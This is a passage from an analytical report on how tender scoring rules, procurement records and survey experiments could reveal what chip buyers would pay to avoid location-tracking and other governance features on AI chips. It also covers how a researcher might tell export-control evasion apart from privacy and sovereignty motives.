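The $3 million that people are paying for a B300 server in Shenzhen doesn't show what they or anyone else would pay to avoid a governance feature. These buyers are getting around export controls, so they are paying for a chip they can't legally buy. One seller told the Washington Post that his customers include Russians and Iranians.

If governed and ungoverned chips were sold side by side, the size of the price gap would give a rough clue to why buyers wanted to avoid the governance features. A Malaysian buyer who pays $100,000 extra for an ungoverned B300 probably isn't doing so to avoid paperwork. The chance to resell the chip in China would explain that premium, but so might a defence contract that forbids outside connections.

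Changes in the gap would be more informative than its size. Miners' *w* for an unrestricted graphics card should have followed mining income, because the limit restricted mining. Similarly, if the premium for ungoverned chips in Malaysia rose and fell with the price of smuggled chips in Shenzhen, the marginal buyer would probably be a reseller. A jump in the premium after a leak of operators' data would suggest a privacy motive. A jump during a dispute with Washington could reflect either concern about sovereignty or resale demand, because such disputes also raise prices in Shenzhen.

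A small price gap doesn't rule out smuggling. Everyone pays the same market price, so if ungoverned chips cost $600 extra, a reseller who would have paid $200,000 extra and a hospital that dislikes the paperwork both pay the same $600.

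## What tenders and contract awards reveal

Public bodies usually buy expensive equipment through a tender, a published invitation to bid that sets out the requirements and the rules for choosing the winner. The buyer generally has to follow those rules, so a tender is binding in a way that a survey answer is not. Nobody appears to have used tenders to put a price on a governance feature, and most of the evidence below concerns rented cloud services rather than chips.

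An authority can make a requirement mandatory and reject any product that fails it, however cheap, or it can score bids so that points for a better product offset a higher price. If a tender requires that chips send no data abroad, we learn that the buyer objects to monitoring but not how much it would pay to avoid it. If the tender awards points for this instead, we can calculate that amount. The winning price is also evidence, but it is of little use without the losing bids. An authority that pays €1.2 million for a sovereign cloud may have turned down an ordinary one at €1 million, or it may have had no other offers.

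### How points turn into prices

Suppose a tender gives 50 points for price, 15 for sovereignty and 35 for everything else. The cheapest bid gets no sovereignty points, a rival gets all 15, and the two score the same on everything else. How much more can the rival charge before it loses?

That depends on the formula for price points. One common formula multiplies 50 by the lowest price and divides by the bid. If *L* is the lowest price and *P* the sovereign bid, the two tie when

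50 × *L*/*P* + 15 = 50, and so *P* = *L*/0.7 = 1.43*L*.

The sovereign bid can be about 43% dearer. Another formula deducts points in proportion to the excess over the lowest price. The tie then comes at

50 × (1 − (*P* − *L*)/*L*) + 15 = 50, and so *P* = 1.30*L*.

The premium is now 30%. On a $30,000 chip, the two formulas allow about $12,900 and $9,000, although the weights are the same.

More generally, if price is worth *k* points and the sovereign bid leads by *s* points on sovereignty, the premium is *s*/(*k* − *s*) under the ratio formula and *s*/*k* under the proportional one. If *s* is at least *k*, the sovereign bid wins at any price under the ratio formula.

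A third bid can change these figures even if it has no chance of winning. Suppose the ordinary bid is €100,000 and a very poor one arrives at €80,000. Under the ratio formula, the ordinary bid now gets only 40 price points, so the sovereign bid can go up to €160,000, a 60% premium over the ordinary bid. Under the proportional formula, it can go up to €124,000, a 24% premium. An analyst therefore needs the formula and the lowest bid as well as the weights.

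Morisset, who works in marketing at the software company Jahia, discusses the weight given to sovereignty in *The 8 digital sovereignty criteria to put in an IT RFP*. She cites the head of Jahia, who says French tenders give sovereignty about 10% of the points and price 50 or 60%, and concludes that 10% against 60% "will not move a single ranking". But by the calculation above, a lead of all 10 points would offset a price about 17 to 20% higher, enough to cover the 15% surcharge that Delos expected for its sovereign cloud. Her conclusion is closer to the truth when bidders get similar sovereignty marks, since a lead of 3 points offsets a price only about 5% higher.

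Some tenders make it easier to see what a buyer would pay for quality. In a Dutch energy tender, Source4Energy treats quality as a notional correction when it evaluates bids. If a chip buyer comparing bids took a notional $500 off the price of every chip without governance features, the tender would imply a premium of $500 per chip for avoiding them.

### When the weights reflect what the buyer values

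A scoring rule's implied price can differ from the buyer's true *w*. In *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993), Yeon-Koo Che studied suppliers who know their own costs better than the buyer does. If the buyer scores each bid by the quality's true value minus the price, the most efficient supplier can win while keeping a large profit. Che showed that a buyer who can commit to a rule does better by giving quality less credit than it is worth, because this makes suppliers compete harder on price. A buyer who can't commit has to score bids by its true preferences, since suppliers expect it to pick the bid it likes best.

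Public authorities can usually commit to their published rules, because losing bidders can challenge an award that breaks them. If an authority followed Che's advice, an implied premium of 30% would be less than the most it would pay.

John Asker and Estelle Cantillon extended this work in *Properties of Scoring Auctions* (2008) to suppliers who differ in several ways. One might be good at producing fast chips cheaply, and another at making them secure. They found that buyers do better by scoring products according to their preferences than by choosing the cheapest product above a minimum standard. A buyer who still excludes products that fall below a minimum standard may be following orders, or may care about something that is hard to score.

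These results apply to scores that fall by a fixed amount for each extra dollar. Under the ratio formula, the first $1,000 above the lowest bid lowers the score more than the next $1,000 does. Even under the proportional formula, the number of points a dollar is worth depends on the lowest bid. Neither formula can exactly represent a buyer who would pay a fixed sum per chip to avoid a feature.

Officials may also choose weights less carefully than these models assume. An official who expects only European bidders can give sovereignty 30 points without paying more for it. The most informative tenders are those where sovereign and ordinary suppliers both bid and the sovereign ones charged more.

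### The European Commission's sovereign cloud

In October 2025 the European Commission launched a tender for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions, worth up to €180 million over six years. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) combined a mandatory minimum with a score. Evaluators rated each bid on eight objectives, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (complete EU control), and rejected any bid below SEAL-2, the minimum for this tender. At SEAL-2, EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but the service still depends on foreign suppliers in important ways.

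Bids above the minimum also received a sovereignty score, which fed into the points for quality. Supply chain counts for 20% of the score. Strategic, operational and technological sovereignty count for 15% each; legal sovereignty, data and AI, and security count for 10% each; and environmental sustainability counts for 5%. A bidder with 40% of the available points on supply chain and 80% on everything else would score 72%.

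The Commission explains that it gave legal sovereignty and security less weight because the procedure already contained significant safeguards on both. So although supply chains received twice the weight of legal sovereignty, the Commission does not necessarily care twice as much about them as about foreign laws. A criterion can have a low weight because a mandatory requirement already covers most of the buyer's concern.

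The award notice, the European Commission's *Multiple Sourcing of EU Sovereign IaaS/PaaS Cloud Services* (2026), puts quality at 70% and price at 30%. It gives neither the price formula nor sovereignty's share of the quality points, and refers readers to the procurement documents. Other tenders can't fill the gap, because, as the European Commission (2024) explained when it set up the purchasing system, each competition has its own award criteria. We can only calculate what different leads would be worth if the Commission had used one of the two formulas above:

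| Lead from sovereignty, out of 100 points overall | Premium, ratio formula | Premium, proportional formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| 4 points | 15% | 13% |
| 10 points | 50% | 33% |
| 20 points | 200% | 67% |

If sovereignty were worth 20 points and two eligible bidders scored 80% and 60% on it, the first would lead by 4 points. The 20-point lead in the last row would require one bidder to score 100% and the other zero, which is hardly possible once the minimum has excluded the least sovereign bids.

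The outcome doesn't establish the price either. According to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026), three of the four winners reached SEAL-3. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2 with Google Cloud technology that only EU companies operate. The Commission was evidently willing to accept American technology on those terms, but the notice doesn't show whether it got a lower price in return. The €180 million is a ceiling on spending across all four contracts, and the Proximus group could win one of them without beating the other three winners.

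The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* has criteria on chips, including where firmware comes from, who has jurisdiction over it, and how independent Europe is in processors. In implementation guidance written after the award, officials describe SEAL-4 as not relevant today because Europe depends on existing supply chains for chips and hardware. If all the bidders rely on the same foreign processors, a criterion about processors can't affect the ranking, whatever its weight. The tender therefore doesn't show what the Commission would pay for chips free of foreign control.

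Some European cloud companies would prefer a pass-or-fail rule. Their association, CISPE, argues in heise online's *Sharp criticism of the EU framework for cloud sovereignty* that a service cannot be 75% sovereign, just as food cannot be 75% organic. Such a rule would be easier to understand, but it would remove the trade-off with price that makes a scored tender useful for estimating *w*.

#### From sovereignty points to a chip feature

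A general sovereignty criterion could still unintentionally put a price on a governance feature. TenderNed's *Assessment framework for the award criterion digital sovereignty*, an annex to a Dutch tender, rates bids from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects. On data residency, a bid gets a 3 if logs and other system-generated data may leave the EU, and must keep all data inside the EU to get a 4.

A cloud company enrolled in Fleet Intelligence continuously reports its machines' behaviour to Nvidia. If those reports go to servers outside the EU and the evaluators count them as system-generated data, the company could drop from a 4 to a 3.

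The annex gives no weights. Suppose its 11 aspects shared 15 points equally, each aspect's points were split evenly over the four steps between levels, and price carried 50 points. One step would then be worth 15 ÷ 11 ÷ 4 = 0.34 points, or about 0.7% of the price under either formula. If chips make up half the cost of the service, one step equals 1.4% of the chips' price, or about $410 on a $30,000 chip. The authority may not have been thinking about chips when it set the weights.

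### Requirements that exclude a product

An exclusion works like an unlimited deduction of points because no discount can make up for it, so it can't be converted into a finite price. The buyer's budget still limits *w*, but the tender doesn't reveal that limit.

The best evidence may come from failed tenders. Suppose an authority requires chips without remote monitoring, gets no offer below €1.3 million and cancels. It then drops the requirement, repeats the tender and buys otherwise identical chips for €1 million. The authority was evidently unwilling or unable to pay €300,000 more to avoid monitoring, so that amount is a ceiling on its *w*.

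The exclusion is often imposed on the buyer. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed. James relays this from Reuters in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*, noting that Reuters's sources were anonymous and that the government had not published the directive. A data centre that switched to Huawei under this order might have happily paid extra for Nvidia.

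The government's motives are also unclear. Chinese authorities blocked AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 partly to protect the developing domestic chip industry, according to *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, a Bloomberg investigation in The Straits Times. That would be a reason to exclude Nvidia even if everyone were certain that its chips had no hidden functions.

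In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no proof of one. This is some of the most direct evidence that proposals for governance features can provoke a government. But the regulator wasn't buying chips, and a company that cancelled an order afterwards may have feared the regulator more than any backdoor in the H20.

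Germany tried a different kind of exclusion after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. In April 2014 its interior ministry told federal buyers to require a "no-spy" declaration from bidders for sensitive IT contracts, stating that they had no legal obligation to pass confidential information to foreign intelligence or security agencies. In June a federal procurement tribunal ruled that buyers couldn't use the declaration to judge a bidder's reliability, because a firm's duties under foreign law are not evidence of its own conduct. The tribunal left open the possibility of a condition on how the winner carries out the contract, and the ministry adopted one. An analyst who counted only the rules for admitting bidders would see the requirement disappear in 2014, even though the government was still concerned.

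### A Chinese university's H200 purchases

Chinese procurement records list prices paid for restricted chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does military research, and the United States put it on an export blacklist in 2001. According to an AFP report in CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs*, the university's cybersecurity school bought two H200s for 796,000 yuan (notice of 4 September 2026), and its management school bought another two for 874,700 yuan (notice of 21 October).

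Outlook India describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026, which includes purchases by other institutions. Dividing each total by the number of chips gives these prices:

| Buyer and month in 2026 | Purchase | Yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October | 2 H200s | 437,350 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, September | 2 H200s | 398,000 |
| Shenzhen University, September | 3 H100s | 256,600 |
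| Beihang University, April | 4 A800s | 122,250 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen, January | 6 A100s | 80,800 |

The university's price per H200 rose by 10% in under seven weeks, but two purchases by different schools are too few to establish a trend. The last two rows show that such comparisons can be misleading. Beihang paid 51% more per A800 than the institution in Shenzhen paid per A100, even though the A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Beihang is unlikely to have paid extra for the slower connections. Prices may have risen between January and April, or the A800s may have had more memory or come with other equipment.

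The reports on these records leave out much of what a hedonic regression would need, such as whether the chips were new, whether they had a warranty, and what else the price covered. The records also contain little about where the chips came from or how the suppliers got them. The price the university paid can't be used to estimate *w*, because the university wasn't choosing between governed and ungoverned chips. The same is true of the price of a smuggled B300 server.

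The purchases suggest that the 2025 inquiry into backdoors didn't deter this university from buying Nvidia chips. The university would have paid less to avoid a suspected hidden function than the H200's advantage over the available Chinese chips was worth to it. This upper limit may be very high. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Bloomberg that military-linked buyers seek Nvidia chips because of their quality and because Huawei's chips are in short supply.

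The university also rents chips. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s each. If each contract covered one server running continuously, the price was about 10.8 yuan per chip-hour. The records don't show where the servers are. If they are abroad, a location check wouldn't expose the university, so it would have less reason to pay a large premium for an ungoverned chip of its own.

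### Coding the texts

The simplest way to compare the wording of many tenders is to make one entry for each relevant clause and record its exact words, the buyer, the product and the date. The researcher also notes whether the clause is used to exclude products, to score bids or to bind the winner after the award. Where the authority has published them, the researcher adds the scoring weight, the price formula and the bids.

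Two people should code the same clauses independently. If each marks 30% of 200 clauses as expressing a sovereignty motive, they would agree on 58% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, the usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.64. Many researchers would call that adequate, but the coders would still disagree about what 30 of the clauses mean.

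Software can collect notices quickly but will also collect their mistakes. One Finnish IT notice on TED, the EU's tender database, lists a criterion of the type "price" with a weight of 60% but describes it as "quality 60%". If sovereignty earned 10 points in that tender, the implied premium under the ratio formula would be 20% with price at 60 points and 33% with price at 40. The same notice mentions in a field about the place of performance that data will not leave the EU or the European Economic Area, so a search of the award criteria alone would miss it. Another TED notice refers readers to the tender documents for its price criterion, and the researcher should record that weight as missing, not as zero.

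Bitkom's *Cloud Sovereignty Criteria* (2026) warns that definitions of sovereignty and the criteria for it differ between jurisdictions, which makes cloud services hard to compare. They can also change within one framework. The Commission called SEAL-3 "Digital Resilience" in October 2025 and "Technological Sovereignty" in its later guidance. It also adjusted the points in its published calculator after the tender, so using the calculator to reconstruct the award may produce different scores from the evaluators'.

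#### Copied clauses

Many authorities copy their requirements from a model text. *Handreiking cloud voor gemeenten* (2026), a cloud guide from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, has one annex of requirements and another of award criteria. If 60 out of 100 tenders used the same clause from such a guide, the sample would contain at most 41 independently written clauses. The researcher should group the copies when calculating margins of error, or the results will look far more certain than they are.

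A town that copies a model clause is still making a choice, since it could leave the clause out. Changes to the model text are more informative, because a town that doubles the suggested weight for sovereignty, or makes a scored criterion mandatory, has probably thought about the requirement.

National politicians can also apply pressure. In *Motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, a motion put to the Dutch parliament, El Boujdaini (2026) asks the government to make digital sovereignty an explicit criterion in IT tenders. If the government did so, an increase in tenders with this criterion would show that officials were following instructions, but the weight they gave it could still reflect their own views.

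#### Deleted notices and private purchases

Both of Northwestern Polytechnical's notices were inaccessible by the time AFP reported on them. Buyers probably delete embarrassing notices more often than ordinary ones, so a researcher who downloads everything in December will miss some of the most relevant purchases from September. It is better to save new notices every day and record when any disappear. A deletion can then be used as evidence that a purchase was sensitive, though a notice may also disappear because a university redesigned its website.

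Even a complete archive would cover only part of the market. Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of tender documents in 2024 for *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* and found ten Chinese buyers of restricted chips. The public databases they used covered only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state bodies. They analysed only tenders with announced winners, a sensible rule because Chinese law requires the buyer to check that a supplier can deliver before naming it the winner. Bloomberg's review included universities that were only seeking H200s, and Bloomberg could not establish whether any had got access to them.

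Neoclouds and other private companies are the main buyers affected by Nvidia's tracking requirement, but they rarely publish tenders. Researchers can't correct for this by giving public tenders more weight, because a ministry with state secrets may have quite different concerns from a company that rents out GPUs. Estimates from tenders should apply only to public buyers, unless private firms agree to share their bidding documents.

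### What the wording shows about motives

Public buyers have reason to describe their concerns precisely in a tender, because bidders need to know what to offer. The Dutch annex has separate scores for control of encryption keys, ownership of the company, how easily another operator could take over the service, and how well the supplier would cope with sanctions. Key control mainly concerns privacy, ownership concerns sovereignty, and ease of handover is largely an operational matter.

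The weights an authority gives these aspects would show which motive matters most to it, especially if they changed who won. An American-owned provider that leaves the keys entirely with the customer could score 5 for key control and 1 for ownership, while a European provider that manages the keys itself could score 2 and 5. If the two charged the same and were equal on everything else, an authority that chose the American provider would be putting privacy ahead of sovereignty.

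Buyers are unlikely to write down an evasion motive. In the tenders that Baptista and colleagues found, the buyers didn't specify what they would use the chips for. The buyer's identity is more useful than the tender's wording. Bloomberg's researchers classed a university as linked to the military if, for example, it was on the American blacklist or did joint research with the armed forces, but not if it had only hosted a military visit or helped with recruitment. Under such a rule, Northwestern Polytechnical clearly has something to fear from a feature that identifies users. But a blacklisted university can have ordinary secrets as well as military ones, and its place on the list doesn't show how much it would pay to protect either.

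Bidders' questions before the deadline may be the most revealing part of a tender, because authorities often publish their answers. Suppose a tender forbids chips that contact an outside server, and a bidder asks whether a location check would be acceptable if it sent no usage data. An authority that says yes was probably worried about confidentiality, while one that would allow the check only if the reports went to its own government was probably worried about foreign control.

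## Telling evasion from privacy and sovereignty concerns

Suppose 30 out of 100 surveyed buyers would pay an extra $600 for a chip without a location check. All 30 might be resellers who ship chips to China, or none might be. Perhaps 10 are resellers, 12 have secret sites and 8 expect trouble with the software. The survey answers would be the same in each case, so surveying 10,000 buyers would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show why they would pay. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that more data of the same kind can't solve it.

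To tell these motives apart, a researcher has to find situations in which buyers with different motives would choose differently. Nobody appears to have tried this with chip buyers. The evidence on how well this approach works comes from elections, digital money and the trade in shell companies.

### Varying what the feature does

A choice experiment can separately vary what the feature reveals, who receives the reports, and whether anyone can use it to disable the chip.

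Buyers have reason to be unsure what a chip would reveal, who would see the data, and whether the chip could be disabled remotely. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that a timing check would place a chip within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about what it is computing. Companies would hold the data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Act wouldn't require a kill switch, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, points out that the Senate's original version told two government departments to study ways of modifying smuggled chips. It fears these studies could lead to a kill switch.

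Nvidia's own requirement is meant to support export-control audits, which brings the US government closer to the data. But Tom's Hardware reported in November that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

Suppose the chip in the survey's standard version reports its location and workload to its American maker, which gives US officials access to the data. The table shows how *w*, the most a buyer would pay to avoid this feature, should change when the researcher alters one part of the feature.

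| Change to the feature | Evasion motive | Privacy motive | Sovereignty motive | Operational motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reports only the country, with no workload data | Falls if the buyer is hiding a banned user, but not if it is hiding the location | Falls sharply | Falls a little | Little change |
| Reports go only to the buyer's own government | Falls if that government won't enforce US rules | Little change | Falls sharply | Little change |
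| Reports go to a neutral body that passes on only proven violations | Little change | Falls if the buyer trusts the body | Falls partway | Little change |
| The feature can also disable the chip | Rises | Little change | Rises sharply | Rises, because of possible outages |
| Scheduled site inspections replace reports from the chip | Falls if the buyer can prepare | Rises if inspectors could see secrets | Depends on who inspects | Rises |
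| The maker installs the feature and pays for any outages | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls sharply |
| The location check becomes harder to fool | Rises if the buyer is hiding the location | Little change | Little change | Falls if there are fewer false alarms |

Inspections are a realistic alternative, since they are one way to comply with the Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. A smuggler should therefore prefer a scheduled visit to a signal from the chip, while a company with a confidential site might prefer the signal to letting inspectors into the building.

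Varying how hard the location check is to fool may be the most useful survey test for smuggling. A lawful company loses nothing from a more reliable check and may get fewer false alarms, but a reseller who smuggles chips loses a chance to escape detection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that some location methods are easy to fool and that timing methods are often unreliable, so a survey could credibly offer a weak version and a strong one. However, a reseller who sees the purpose of the question can answer as a lawful company would.

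#### Testing combinations

The researcher needs to test changes in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose a survey produces these average values of *w*, as a percentage of the chip's price:

| What the chip reports | To US officials | To the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Location and workload | 12% | 9% |
| Country only | 5% | 2% |

Removing workload data from the reports lowers *w* by 7 points, regardless of who receives them. Sending the reports to the home government lowers *w* by 3 points, regardless of what they contain. The remaining 2% might come from installation costs, distrust or evasion.

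But if the four figures were 12%, 2%, 2% and 2%, almost all of the buyers' objection would be to US officials seeing their workloads. Either change alone would lower *w* by 10 points, so an analyst who tested the changes separately and added the results would attribute 20 points to them, which is more than the original 12%.

Testing such combinations requires more respondents. Estimating how much the effect of one change depends on another takes four times as many as estimating a simple effect of the same size with the same precision.

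Some privacy concerns are about bargaining, which a survey can also test. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants answered a survey knowing that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price at which they could buy a lottery. They could pay £0.10 to hide their answers from the seller and receive an anonymous price. A neocloud might similarly worry that Nvidia will charge it more after seeing how heavily it uses the chips. The researcher could tell half the respondents that their contract forbids Nvidia from using the reports for pricing. If *w* is lower in that half, fear of higher prices was part of the objection.

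#### Where the predictions fail

A smuggler and a buyer worried about sovereignty may both want their own government to receive the reports. A national computing centre might trust its government to protect public infrastructure, while a reseller in the same country might expect officials to ignore violations of American law. The researcher could add a condition that the government must report confirmed violations to the US government. This would put off the reseller, but it could also put off the computing centre, because it gives some power back to a foreign government.

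Lawful buyers who distrust the privacy technology can also look like smugglers. Suppose the survey offers a chip that sends only an encrypted answer to the question "Are you in Malaysia?" A company that cares only about privacy should accept the chip, but it may refuse if its security staff doubt that the chip sends nothing else.

Buyers would have some historical grounds for distrusting the software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy recalls the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. The government repeatedly said the device was secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access mechanism. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund rejects the comparison, saying that location software, unlike the Clipper chip, couldn't read anyone's data. A buyer who doesn't believe that claim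 may refuse the software for a lawful reason.

To detect this kind of distrust, the researcher can ask buyers how likely they think it is that the chip reports more than its maker admits. The survey can also offer a version whose code an independent laboratory has checked. If *w* is lower for that version, distrust explains part of the buyer's original *w*. A smuggler gains little from the laboratory's check, because the feature would cause it trouble even if it worked as described. But a buyer who also distrusts the laboratory would still look like a smuggler.

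Some evaders, such as a cloud company that rents chips to a banned customer, could pass every location check. The survey could reveal their motive only by varying whether the feature identifies the chip's user. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, Grunewald's institute, suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. If the registry recorded each chip's real users as well as its owner, these evaders would object, but a lawful neocloud with confidential customers might too.

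### When the motives coincide

For some buyers, the same purchase creates both an evasion motive and a sovereignty motive. Baptista and colleagues reported in 2024 that buying and selling restricted Nvidia chips was not illegal in China, even though US law barred Nvidia and its partners from supplying them. A Chinese university might want to avoid a location check that would expose a purchase American rules forbid but Chinese law allows. This is an evasion motive as defined here, but the university could also sincerely object that a foreign government has no right to decide what it buys.

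Asking what the university would pay to avoid the check, with and without a US licence for the chips, would help separate evasion from other motives. If it would pay $20,000 per chip without a licence and $4,000 with one, the $16,000 difference is due to the ban. The other $4,000 must have another cause, such as secrecy or dislike of American monitoring. Changing who receives the reports wouldn't help, because the university would prefer a Chinese regulator to an American agency whether it wanted to evade the ban or disliked American monitoring.

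Whether the $16,000 counts as evasion or sovereignty depends on how those terms are defined. It would be clearer to report whether the purchase breaks American rules and whether it breaks the buyer's own law. Policymakers in Washington and Beijing could then decide which buyers' losses to count.

Buyers can also avoid American controls without breaking them, by buying products the controls don't cover. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under ITAR, the same export rules that cover missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article's author, who voted for the 1998 rules as a congressman, argues that they were a mistake and that the Chip Security Act would repeat it.

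A chip buyer might want to be able to resell its machines in five years without asking the US government for permission. Planning to resell without a required licence is evasion, but a buyer who would apply for the licence and expects months of delay has an operational motive. A question about resale plans would have to mention the licence to distinguish these motives.

### Asking about evasion indirectly

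Few companies will admit in a survey to smuggling. Baptista and colleagues note that people who violate US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison. Researchers studying bribery, drug use and other sensitive topics have developed questions that let people answer truthfully without revealing what they personally did.

#### List experiments

In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides companies into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, for example that the company bought used servers last year, changed its main software supplier, rents computing time to a university, or missed a delivery deadline. The other group sees those four statements and one more: "We have moved chips, or let someone use them, in a way that US export rules forbid." Each company says only how many of the statements are true.

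If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the researcher estimates that the fifth statement is true of 10% of companies. A company that answers "two" doesn't reveal which statements are true of it. But if all five are true, an honest answer reveals that the fifth is, so the four harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same company.

The method needs a very large sample because the answers to the harmless statements vary so much. The number of companies needed in each group is

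*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *δ* is the share the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 is for a test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the share if it is real. With a standard deviation of 1 and a share of 10%, this comes to about 1,570 companies per group, or 3,140 in total.

There may not be that many large chip buyers. No reliable count appears to exist, but the research firm Liquid Compute tracks just over 200 data-centre companies. If 200 took part, 100 in each group, the survey could reliably detect a share only if it were about 40% or more. An estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 28 points.

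The researcher could reduce the sample needed by choosing statements whose truth varies less. If that lowered the standard deviation to 0.5, about 390 companies per group would be enough, which is still nearly four times the number on Liquid Compute's list.

#### Randomised response

Another method uses chance to hide each company's true answer. Before answering whether it has broken export rules, the company privately rolls a die. It must say yes if it rolls a one, say no if it rolls a six, and answer truthfully otherwise. The researcher never sees the roll, so a yes may only mean that the company rolled a one.

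If 10% of companies have broken the rules and everyone follows the instructions, the share answering yes will be

1/6 + (4/6 × 0.10) = 23.3%.

The researcher can reverse this calculation to recover the 10%. This method needs about 270 companies to have the same 80% chance of detecting a 10% share, compared with 3,140 for the list experiment. With 200 companies, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

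However, an innocent company that rolls a one has to say yes to a question about a serious crime. Suppose half of the companies that roll a one say no, while everyone else follows the instructions. The share answering yes falls to 15%, and the estimate becomes −2.5%, which is impossible. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in a series of experiments. Some estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative.

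#### How well indirect questions work

Researchers can check these methods when they know the true answer. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey responses about a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi with the official count. Direct questions considerably underestimated the vote against the measure. List experiments came closer, and randomised response came closer still.

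Randomised response worked much less well with people who had something more serious to hide. For *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) interviewed people in Germany who had been convicted of offences. Only around 60% admitted it, and randomised response did not significantly increase that share. Smugglers who have never faced a court have even more reason to lie.

Small shares are especially hard to measure because some people answer carelessly. In *Alien Abduction and Voter Impersonation in the 2012 U.S. General Election* (2014), Ahlquist, Mayer and Jackman used list experiments to estimate how many Americans had voted under someone else's name. They found that about the same share reported being abducted by aliens. A survey of chip buyers should include a statement that can't be true, to measure the share that errors alone produce.

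Indirect questions may also add more error than they remove. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) collected 30 years of list experiments for *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that dishonesty usually changed the answers to direct questions by less than 10 percentage points. Chip smuggling could be an exception, but if 10% of 200 surveyed companies smuggle chips and all of them deny it, a direct question is wrong by 10 points, while a list experiment could easily be wrong by 20.

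Even a good estimate of the number of smugglers doesn't give their *w*. To estimate *w*, the researcher has to ask the sensitive question of companies that made a particular choice. If 40 of the 200 companies chose an ungoverned chip that cost 10% more, randomised response might produce an estimate that 30% of those 40 had broken the rules. The margin of error would be about 22 points, so the true share could be between 8% and 52%.

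### Menus with a private version

Instead of asking about motives, a seller could offer a version of the feature that removes the most common lawful objections, at a discount, and see who still refuses it. The menu might look like this:

| Version | Price | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $30,000 | Location and workload, to the chipmaker |
| Private | $29,400 | Whether the chip is in the declared country, using software that the buyer runs and can inspect |
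| Ungoverned | $31,500 | Nothing |

A buyer who cares only about privacy should prefer the private version to the standard one, because it costs less and reveals less. If the buyer still chooses the ungoverned chip, it pays $2,100 more per chip than it would for the private version, so avoiding whatever else it objects to in that version must be worth at least that much.

A buyer that refuses the private version still has some objection, but the refusal doesn't show what it is. The buyer might be a smuggler, doubt that the software works as described, lack the staff to run it, or forbid its machines to connect to any outside server. The seller can narrow this down by offering more options. For sites with no outside connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act would allow an on-site audit or a certificate from a company headquartered in America that keeps secure control of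 the chips. If a defence contractor refuses the private version but accepts an audit, it probably objected to the connection.

Accepting the private version doesn't prove that a buyer is honest either. Wang (2021) shows why with a theoretical model of a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of cash. In the model, some sellers take cash to hide their income from the tax authorities. They switch to the digital currency even though it is less anonymous, because it pays interest. The government can then see more of their income and has more reason to audit them, so tax evasion falls.

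Smugglers could make the same calculation. Suppose a reseller thinks that the private version would expose 1% of diverted chips and that each exposure would cost it $50,000. The expected cost is $500 per diverted chip, so the $600 discount is worth taking. A larger discount would attract more lawful buyers but also more smugglers who expect not to be caught.

A government might be happy to see smugglers accept a chip that could expose them, but their choice hides the motive that an analyst needs to identify to estimate how much smugglers would pay. The menu works better as a test when the check is effective, because a reseller who expects to make $225,000 on each smuggled chip has little reason to risk that profit for a $600 discount.

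### Experiments with anonymous digital money

Digital money raises a similar problem, since people may want anonymous payments to protect their privacy or to evade tax. Central banks considering digital currencies have reason to find out which, and researchers have run experiments on how much anonymity matters to people.

Elsinger, Stix and Summer (2026), in *Designing a digital euro*, asked Austrian consumers about different versions of a digital euro. Making payments fully anonymous, rather than visible to the user's bank, raised the likelihood of adoption by only 1 percentage point on average. A saving of €10 a month raised it by 8 points, and a guarantee of full reimbursement after theft or loss by 23. For about two-thirds of respondents, financial incentives outweighed concerns about privacy.

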